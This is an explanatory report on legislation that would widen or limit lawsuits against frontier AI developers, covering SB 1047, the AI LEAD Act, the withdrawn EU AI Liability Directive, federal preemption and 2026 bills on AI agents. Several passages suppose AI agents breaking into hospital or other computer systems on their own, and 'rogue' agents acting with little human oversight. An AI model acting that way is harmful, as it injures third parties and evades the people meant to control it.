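# Legislation that would expand or curb lawsuits against frontier AI developers

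## How AI developers can be sued today, and the four measures in dispute

Liability law determines who pays when a person, business or product causes harm. Since 2022, lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have proposed measures that would make it easier or harder to sue the companies that build advanced AI. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bills usually define them by the amount of computing power or money used in training. A lawsuit may name both the developer and the deployer, a business or person that uses someone else's model, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot.

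Four measures have drawn much of the attention. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have let the state's attorney general sue frontier developers over failures to guard against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's legislative record, *California Senate Bill 1047*. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would give people harmed by an AI system a right to sue in federal court. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to lighten the burden of proof on victims, and withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Finally, the White House and some members of Congress want federal law to override state AI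 laws, which could remove some current grounds for suing.

None of this has created a new right to sue, so anyone who sues an AI developer today has to use older law.

### The routes to court

In St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings, a 2026 New York case, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot, responding to users' prompts, altered photographs of her into sexually explicit and demeaning images. She sued the developer and did not name the users. The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists nine causes of action, or legal grounds for suing, in her complaint, including negligence, three kinds of strict product liability, public nuisance and deceptive business practices. Plaintiffs ordinarily plead many claims at once because one successful claim can be enough to recover, and the claims differ a good deal in what the plaintiff has to prove.

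Negligence is the broadest of these claims. Anyone who has been injured can bring it, as can the estate or family of someone who has died. The plaintiff has to prove that, more likely than not, the developer owed people in that position a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done, and thereby caused a harm for which courts award money. The usual remedy is damages, with punitive damages added in rare cases of outrageous conduct. Courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a firm whose accounts an AI agent has emptied may do worse in court than someone with a physical injury. There is also no settled view of what a reasonably careful frontier developer does before releasing a model, so each side would call experts and a jury would have to choose between them.

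Product liability depends on the condition of the product. An injured person can sue the maker without having bought anything from it, but must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a cracked bolt in one car out of thousands. A design defect affects every copy. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm, while in others the test is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that the maker knew of or should have foreseen. A plaintiff can also sue for breach of express warranty, which is a broken promise about the product. Here too the remedy is damages.

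Lawyers describe much of product liability law as strict liability, meaning that the maker is liable however careful it was. That is accurate for manufacturing defects, but it overstates the difference from negligence in design and warning cases. A court that asks whether another design was "reasonable", or whether a risk was foreseeable, is applying something close to a negligence test. This matters for AI because most complaints will concern design or warnings, and because the AI LEAD Act borrows heavily from product liability law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's commentary on the bill, describes its failure-to-warn provisions as closely aligned with the traditional rules.

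Public nuisance is mainly a claim for governments. A state, county or city must prove that the defendant helped create an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as public health or safety. The main remedy is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Courts can also make the defendant pay to repair the damage, and American states and cities sought such money from opioid manufacturers for treatment programmes. Governments find the claim attractive because they need not trace each victim's injury to a particular sale, but courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers companies that make and sell a lawful product. A private person can sue only after suffering a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. The harm to the plaintiff in St. Clair is plain enough, but her nuisance claim looks awkward because the right at stake seems to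 be hers rather than the public's.

State attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection statutes, which exist in every state and forbid deceptive business practices and, in most states, unfair ones. The attorney general must typically prove that a company said or omitted something in a way likely to mislead consumers on a point that matters to them, but usually need not prove that a particular customer relied on the statement or was injured. Courts can order the company to stop the practice, refund customers and pay civil penalties to the government. Penalties apply to each violation, up to $2,500 under California's main statute, and a product with millions of users can generate many violations. Many states also let private people sue under these statutes, though they usually have to prove more.

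A frontier developer's obvious legal exposure is its own safety publicity. If a company promises to test every model before release and then skips the tests, an attorney general has grounds to sue it for deception. The deception claim would be much weaker if the company had released the same untested model without promising anything. Consumer law regulates what companies tell their customers and addresses dangerous technology only indirectly.

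### Three obstacles

The claims share some weak points, and the bills address three of them.

One question is whether software counts as a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of tort law, begins its definition of a product with tangible property. A chatbot that people reach through a web browser looks more like a service. Its answers look like information or speech, and courts have long hesitated to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product. A judge who decides that a model is not a product will dismiss the strict liability claims, leaving the plaintiff with negligence and any other claims in the complaint. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question for claims under the bill by treating every "artificial intelligence system" as a product. Its definition of that term is broad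 enough to cover programs far simpler than a chatbot.

The European Union's revised product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people even when the company is not at fault, but not for money that the agent loses.

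The need to prove causation is harder to remove through legislation. A plaintiff must prove that the harm would not have happened without the developer's failure, and that the two are closely enough connected for the law to hold the developer responsible (proximate cause). If a patient follows a chatbot's advice and swallows a dangerous dose of a drug, the chat log may prove that the model gave the advice, but it does not prove that a particular lapse by the developer, such as skipping a test or failing to check some training data, caused the harmful answer. Even the developer's engineers may not know whether it did. The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone sues.

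The developer also holds most of the relevant records. In American courts, a plaintiff can demand them during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Many European systems give plaintiffs far weaker rights to demand documents. This helps explain why the Commission's proposal combined a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems with a rebuttable presumption of causality, which a court accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. The AI LEAD Act would give plaintiffs milder help by letting a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence when the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

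A lawsuit against a developer is harder to win when a third party deliberately used the model to cause harm. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write the code that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family could sue the gang if anyone found it, while the developer is easy to find and has money to pay damages. But a deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the legal chain between a company's carelessness and the harm. The main exception is when the crime was foreseeable, and it is strongest when the risk of that particular crime is what made the company's conduct careless.

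Many frontier developers test their models for hacking ability and publish the results, so they would have difficulty convincing a jury that they could not foresee hacking. But foreseeability alone does not win the case. The family would still have to prove that a reasonable safeguard was available and would have stopped this gang, which might have turned to another model or an ordinary search engine instead. The strict liability provision in the AI LEAD Act extends to misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. SB 1047 covered catastrophes that a model "materially enabled" as well as those it caused, with an exception for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

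AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, complicate this further because the software may commit a harmful act without a human wrongdoer. Two proposals from October 2026 address this problem. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would clarify when developers are liable for harm that their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would expose both the developers and the operators of the agents to civil and criminal liability.

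### Preemption and savings clauses

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Under the U.S. Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict, and Congress can also expressly displace state law on a subject. An express clause may set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows stricter rules but not weaker ones. The wording matters for lawsuits because negligence, product liability and public nuisance are mostly state law. If Congress barred states from imposing any "requirement" on AI developers, a company could argue that the bar covers jury awards as well as regulations, since having to pay damages for a design puts pressure on a company to change it. A savings clause can defeat some or all of that argument by listing the laws or claims that the statute leaves in force. A clause that saves "generally applicable law" would probably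 protect an ordinary negligence suit, because every business has a duty to take reasonable care, but a state statute written only for AI could still be preempted. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a savings clause of this type, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would set a floor. SB 1047, a state bill, preserved other legal remedies and did not apply where federal law preempted it.

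### The four measures side by side

Of the four measures, only SB 1047 dealt exclusively with frontier models. It would initially have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and versions of them trained further at a cost of more than $10 million. Most of its duties fell on the developers of those models, but it also bound their auditors and the operators of computing clusters whose customers used enough computing power to train one. The attorney general could seek penalties from auditors and operators too. The AI LEAD Act has no size or cost threshold, so it treats a small company with one app as a developer, just as it does OpenAI. The EU proposal also concerned AI systems in general. The preemption proposals differ in scope. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge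 state AI laws, whether or not they concern frontier models. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes the act's preemption as limited to new state obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

The withdrawal of the EU directive took away no existing rights, so it narrows lawsuits only compared with what the Commission had proposed. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that EU lawmakers had split over bringing AI liability rules back. In the US, bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

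| Measure | Date | Who could sue | Effect on lawsuits | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024 | State attorney general; employees, over retaliation | Would have widened them | Frontier developers, their auditors and operators of large computing clusters | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate) | Introduced September 2025 | Individuals, classes, state attorneys general, U.S. Attorney General | Would widen them | AI systems in general | Not enacted; still at the "introduced" stage in August 2026, per Steptoe |
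| Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive (EU) | Proposed September 2022, withdrawn October 2025 | Under the proposal, injured people in national courts | Narrows them compared with the proposal | AI systems in general; disclosure orders for high-risk AI | Withdrawn; lawmakers divided over new rules |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Executive order December 2025; FRONTIER Act 2026 | No new plaintiffs | Could narrow them, depending on the savings clauses | State AI laws in general (order); mainly frontier developers (FRONTIER Act) | Order in place; no statute; FRONTIER Act under revision, per Broadband Breakfast |

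## The case for widening lawsuits, in SB 1047 and the AI LEAD Act

Supporters of wider liability argue that developers will take more care if they have to pay for the harm their models do. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by five percentage points, which makes it worth about $50 million to the public. A developer that expects to pay for the accident will buy the safeguard, while one that expects others to bear the loss will save $20 million by going without. On this view, legislators don't have to know which safeguard is best, because liability gives the company that knows most about the model a reason to find out. Durbin made the same argument when he introduced the AI LEAD Act, predicting in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* that the bill "will force AI companies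 to develop their products with safety in mind".

Supporters also want the company that sold an AI system to bear victims' losses, even if liability changed no developer's behaviour. In the same release, Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked why AI should be different.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told senators that current liability rules would work well in some respects but would do too little to deter malicious misuse. It said the rules could also penalise the wrong people and leave victims with nothing, and warned that courts, which see one case at a time, might adapt slowly. SB 1047 mostly addressed deterrence, while the AI LEAD Act would also compensate victims directly.

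### What SB 1047 let the attorney general sue over

The bill's threshold of 10^26 computing operations would have applied until 2027, when a state agency was to reset it. The $100 million threshold would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become a developer in its own right if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

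Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which the California Legislature defined as any of four things that a covered model caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
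- other grave harm of comparable severity

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make it possible to shut down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, produce a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Breaching any of these duties was a violation.

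The main issue at trial would often have been whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill would have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would have made a company more vulnerable to liability if it lagged behind its competitors. It would also have given every company some protection if the whole industry was careless, although the bill made none of the factors conclusive.

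The largest penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The calculation ignored salaries, revenue and the size of the harm, so if that model had enabled a $500 million cyberattack, the developer's first penalty would have been at most 2% of the damage.

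Damages could have made up the difference, since the attorney general could seek compensatory and punitive damages as well as injunctions and legal costs. But the bill did not specify whose losses the attorney general could claim or who would receive the damages. It named a recipient only for the penalties, which would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers, and courts could disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up unreasonably to avoid paying. Penalties for auditors and operators of computing clusters were much lower, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

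### Did a suit require critical harm?

The final text of SB 1047 did not require the attorney general to wait for a catastrophe before suing, though commentators disagreed on this point. It authorised a civil action for "a violation of this chapter", and the 10% and 30% penalties applied when a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

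SB 1047 defined most of its duties in terms of critical harm. If a chatbot gave one patient bad medical advice, the developer would not have been liable under the bill unless it had also breached one of those duties and the breach had caused the injury. If thieves copied a poorly protected model and used it to empty a small firm's bank account, the loss would not have been a critical harm. The attorney general could still have sought the penalty, because the developer's breach of its security duty had led to a theft.

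SB 1047 did not require harm for an injunction. If a developer skipped its audit or never wrote a protocol, the attorney general could apparently have asked a court to order it to comply before anyone was hurt. Because of the veto, no court tested that reading.

The August 2024 amendment to SB 1047 removed the threat of a large penalty for carelessness alone, but the state could still seek a court order before harm was done or imminent. The usual account, that the amendment ended lawsuits over careless practices at that stage, therefore needs qualifying. In earlier versions the state could seek large penalties for inadequate precautions even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic objected in a letter that July, arguing that AI safety was too young a field for the state to enforce detailed standards in advance. It wanted the bill to concentrate on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes,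 with the quality of a company's protocol counting for or against it. The Assembly's appropriations committee adopted much of this on 15 August. It tied the main penalty to harm or imminent risk, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care.

The change weakened the deterrence argument. A penalty imposed only after harm deters a company less when the harm could cost more than everything the company owns, and SB 1047 was written for harms of that size.

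### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it light-touch given the risks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. After the amendment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

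OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. OpenAI mainly argued that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the liability itself. She wrote that the bill would hold the original developer responsible when someone else misused its model, even though no developer can predict every use, and that developers would become defensive and share less. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the bomb rather than the motor.

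Wiener replied that people injured by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, whatever the developer's size. SB 1047 allowed only the attorney general to sue over safety failures, and only over the most expensive models. He was right about who could sue, but SB 1047 covered harm caused by third parties more readily than negligence law does, and it required developers to assess what could go wrong when other people modified their models. Li was therefore right that the bill increased developers' legal exposure. The increase was limited because a developer that took reasonable care against foreseeable misuse would have met the standard, even if it had not foreseen everything.

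Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on liability or object to the attorney general's powers or the penalties, and he wrote that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. Less than two weeks earlier he had spoken publicly of a possible "chilling effect" on open-source developers, a concern close to Li's, but he left that out of the message.

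Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It keeps enforcement by the attorney general but changes what the state can sue over. Large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. If they fail to, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, even if no one was hurt. The act has no general duty to prevent catastrophe and no equivalent of SB 1047's damages provision. For the developer of a $1 billion model, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, compared with $100 million under SB 1047. Like SB 1047, the act lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

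### What the AI LEAD Act would let people sue for

SB 1047 gave injured people no new claim of their own. The AI LEAD Act would give them four against developers, each of which they would have to prove on the balance of probabilities.

The first is careless design. Normally the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is not required if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The U.S. Senate bill defines design broadly enough to include the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily defend itself by arguing that nobody designed the behaviour. Breaking an applicable safety law would make the product defective for the risks that law addresses. Obeying the law would count in the developer's favour but would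 not decide the case.

A plaintiff could also sue over a broken express warranty, or over inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk the developer knew of or should have foreseen. The fourth claim, strict liability, covers a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people use it or foreseeably misuse it.

The boundary between the first claim and the fourth is unclear. The bill requires proof of an alternative design for the first but does not define "defective condition" for the fourth. A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore plead a dangerous design under the fourth claim, as strict liability, and try to avoid proving that a better design existed. The developer would answer that every complaint about design requires that proof. If courts sided with plaintiffs, the fourth claim could make the first redundant, and the bill would go well beyond ordinary product liability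 law as many states apply it.

The bill also defines harm more broadly, to include financial and reputational loss, emotional distress, and the "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. If an AI agent lost someone's savings, that person would not face the usual obstacle to negligence claims for purely financial loss. A company might not be able to sue, however. The relevant sections impose liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but the list of who may sue names only individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General. All of them could seek injunctions and damages for individuals. The U.S. Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, but the bill sets no amount for them.

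Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system without the developer's authorisation, or intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case, as long as the developer was also a defendant and able to pay. For example, a bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model and uses it as intended could get out of the lawsuit if the developer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. If the developer is bankrupt, or abroad and outside that jurisdiction, the bank may have to pay instead. It could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but would probably recover little. The bill tries to reduce this problem by requiring foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers.

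Developers could not use terms of service or contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The wording appears broad enough to cover clauses, common in consumer technology, that stop users from joining a class action or going to court.

A developer would not have to warn about an obvious risk, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. People would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would not start until the child turned 18.

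The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over an earlier injury. This matters to families like those of the three parents who testified, at the hearing where Durbin previewed the bill, that AI chatbots had harmed their children. *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, a commentary from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, raises due-process and fairness concerns about this provision. The U.S. Supreme Court has often let Congress attach civil liability to past conduct when it does so clearly and for a rational purpose, so the fairness objection is probably stronger than the due-process one.

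**State law.** The bill sets only minimum protections, so it would displace state law only where the two conflict. Leake & Andersson count about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025, and describe the bill as a safety net beneath them. Developers would face new federal claims in addition to the state ones.

### Who backs the AI LEAD Act, and where it stands

Most of the endorsers are child-safety and technology-accountability groups, including Fairplay, Encode AI and the Tech Justice Law Project. Adam Billen of Encode AI argued that Congress was wrong to give social media companies broad immunity for what users post, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* praised the sponsors for placing responsibility on AI companies. One AI company, Bria AI,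 endorsed the bill, although its representative valued clear standards more than punishment after the fact. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, also supports the bill, which would bring its members business.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacked the AI LEAD Act within days, describing it as part of a new legal and regulatory regime that would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors answer, in a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems and only makes them accountable for their choices. This is a fair answer to the charge of regulation, but it is less reassuring to a small software company worried about lawsuits, because the bill has no size threshold and careful work is no defence to the strict liability claim.

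Durbin's Senate cosponsors include Hawley, the Democrat Peter Welch, who joined in March 2026, and Angus King, an independent. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced and had advanced no further by the end of August 2026. Durbin retires when this Congress ends, so another senator would have to lead any new attempt. Some of the bill's approach may survive in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, which includes similar product-liability rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* discusses that draft.

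### The proposals of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on advanced AI, published model bills in July 2026. By autumn the debate in Congress had turned to AI agents that break into computer systems.

The Trump administration also favours liability to some extent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But existing law may not cover AI agents. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*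 (Stanciuc, 2026) that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave no one liable.

Hawley and Murphy want to amend that statute. Hawley announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 29 September 2026 and promoted it at a Senate hearing the next day. He said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a more detailed Chinese-language news report, suggests a lower bar for developers. They would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, and criminal law seldom punishes carelessness alone. Operators would be liable if they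 knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support some civil cases, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel were more worried about falling behind China.

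Trahan's draft comes closer to what Ohm asked for. Stanciuc reports that the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, would make developers liable for harm caused by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu says it would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help people who never used the agent or agreed to its terms. Trahan, who sits on the House committee that handles much technology legislation, released it for comment as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service, and had not yet introduced it as a bill. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, a suit under the Hawley–Murphy bill would depend largely on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. Under Trahan's draft, the hospital could win even if they were.

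## The case for limiting lawsuits, in the EU withdrawal and federal preemption

Trahan, who wrote the CLAIM Act draft, is also a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state AI laws. Supporting both bills is consistent because a preemption clause blocks an injured person's lawsuit only if its wording covers such suits.

Negligence, product liability and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, so people who want fewer new grounds for suing usually argue first that legislatures should wait until courts have shown where the gaps are. They add that overlapping rules add expense and delay even when each rule is sensible. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and if three states set different requirements, it must reconcile them or build to the strictest. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned in *Obernolte, Trahan release a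 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave America behind China. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the milder argument that consistent national standards support innovation better than fragmented ones.

There is also an economic argument that broad liability could lead a developer to hold back a medical model that would help far more patients than it hurt. The developer collects only part of the value its model creates, but it might pay for nearly all of the harm. How much this matters depends on how often courts would make careful developers pay.

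### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The European Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 would have changed how a victim could prove a case, while leaving each country's rules on fault and damages largely in place.

Suppose an employer rejects a woman's job application after its software gives her a low score, and she suspects that the software marks women down. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes recruitment software as high-risk, so she could have used the proposal's first device, disclosure. She would have asked the software company for its records. If it refused, and she could show that her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered it to hand over what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the company disobeyed the order once she had sued, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

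Suppose the records show that the company never checked its training data for bias, which the AI Act requires. She still has to connect that lapse to her own score, which might have been low because of her short work history. Under the rebuttable presumption, if the lapse had probably influenced the score and she proved that the score cost her the job, the court would have presumed that the lapse caused the score. The company could have rebutted this, perhaps by running her application through a corrected model and getting the same result. It could also have avoided the presumption by showing that she had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself.

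The presumption covered only the causal link between the company's fault and the software's output. National law would still have decided whether losing a job opportunity deserved compensation. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, so the proposal would have made more difference to a claim against the software company than to one against the employer.

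### Why the Commission withdrew it

Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the AI Act was finished, and the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. That September, according to the European Parliament, a study by its research service recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI, combining fault-based and strict liability, and turning the proposal into a regulation on software that would apply directly in every member state.

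The Commission instead listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to try another approach. The formal notice followed on 6 October.

Parliament's committees disagreed about the proposal. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who led work on it in the legal affairs committee, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies. The internal market committee said in May 2025 that adopting the directive would be "premature and unnecessary", and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Technology trade associations had argued much the same, saying that companies were still adapting to the AI Act and a revised product liability directive, and that nobody yet knew what those laws would fail to cover. BEUC, the federation of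 European consumer groups, had criticised the proposal as too weak because victims would still have had to prove fault.

In Europe, the argument for a single standard favoured the directive. Without it, a victim's chances depend on which of 27 countries' fault and evidence rules apply, and a company selling across the EU has to know them all. Businesses that wanted the directive withdrawn were in effect choosing differing old rules over uniform new ones. That is reasonable if the old rules are milder, but it suggests that uniformity was not their main concern.

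Some critics blamed American pressure for the withdrawal, but the public record doesn't show that it decided the matter. On the day the Commission adopted its work programme, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A work programme takes weeks to prepare, so his speech is unlikely to have caused the decision. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, said the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive. The Commission would probably deny yielding to Washington in any case, so the better evidence is that members of the European Parliament were already divided over the need for common rules in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The prospect of a trade dispute may still have made a stalled proposal easier to drop.

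### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The revised directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, but not property or data that the victim used only for professional purposes.

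For these kinds of harm, claimants still have much of what the withdrawn proposal offered. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to prove fault. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale if it still controls the product, for example through software updates.

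The directive does not help the rejected job applicant, because its preamble says that discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability. Companies can't claim under it either. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. For frontier developers, the most useful exception may be the development-risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states can remove that defence in some circumstances. Where it remains, a developer might invoke it for a dangerous ability that no existing test could detect, though it would struggle if other laboratories had already published a warning.

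### When preemption blocks an injury suit

In the United States, the Supreme Court has decided several cases on whether the wording of a federal statute blocks injury suits.

Rose Cipollone sued cigarette makers, and her family continued the case after she died of lung cancer. A 1969 federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. In Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1992), the Supreme Court's controlling opinion held that a "requirement" includes a duty that a jury enforces by awarding damages. The law therefore blocked the claim that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. The fraud claims survived because they rested on a general duty not to deceive, and the claims for broken promises survived because they rested on the companies' own words.

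Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery. Federal law barred states from setting medical device "requirements" that differed from or added to the federal ones, and the Food and Drug Administration had approved this catheter before it went on sale. The Court threw out the patient's design and labelling claims. He could have sued under state law only for conduct that also broke the federal rules.

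The plaintiff won in Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), after a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard. The federal boating statute preempted "a law or regulation" that set a different safety standard. The Court read those words to mean statutes and regulations, not negligence and product liability claims. The statute's savings clause supported that reading because it preserved common-law liability (liability under rules that judges have developed case by case). The Court also held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not bar the suit.

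A savings clause does not always prevent preemption. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, despite a clause preserving common-law liability, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A developer could make a similar argument if federal rules deliberately gave it a choice of safeguards and a jury then held it liable for choosing the wrong one.

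### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The House passed the broadest proposal in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. One exception covered laws that imposed no substantive requirement on AI, but the text counted "civil liability" as such a requirement. A generally applicable law could have survived if it treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. An ordinary negligence suit might have passed that test, but a developer could have argued that no other system functions like a frontier model. Senators shortened the ban to five years and then removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

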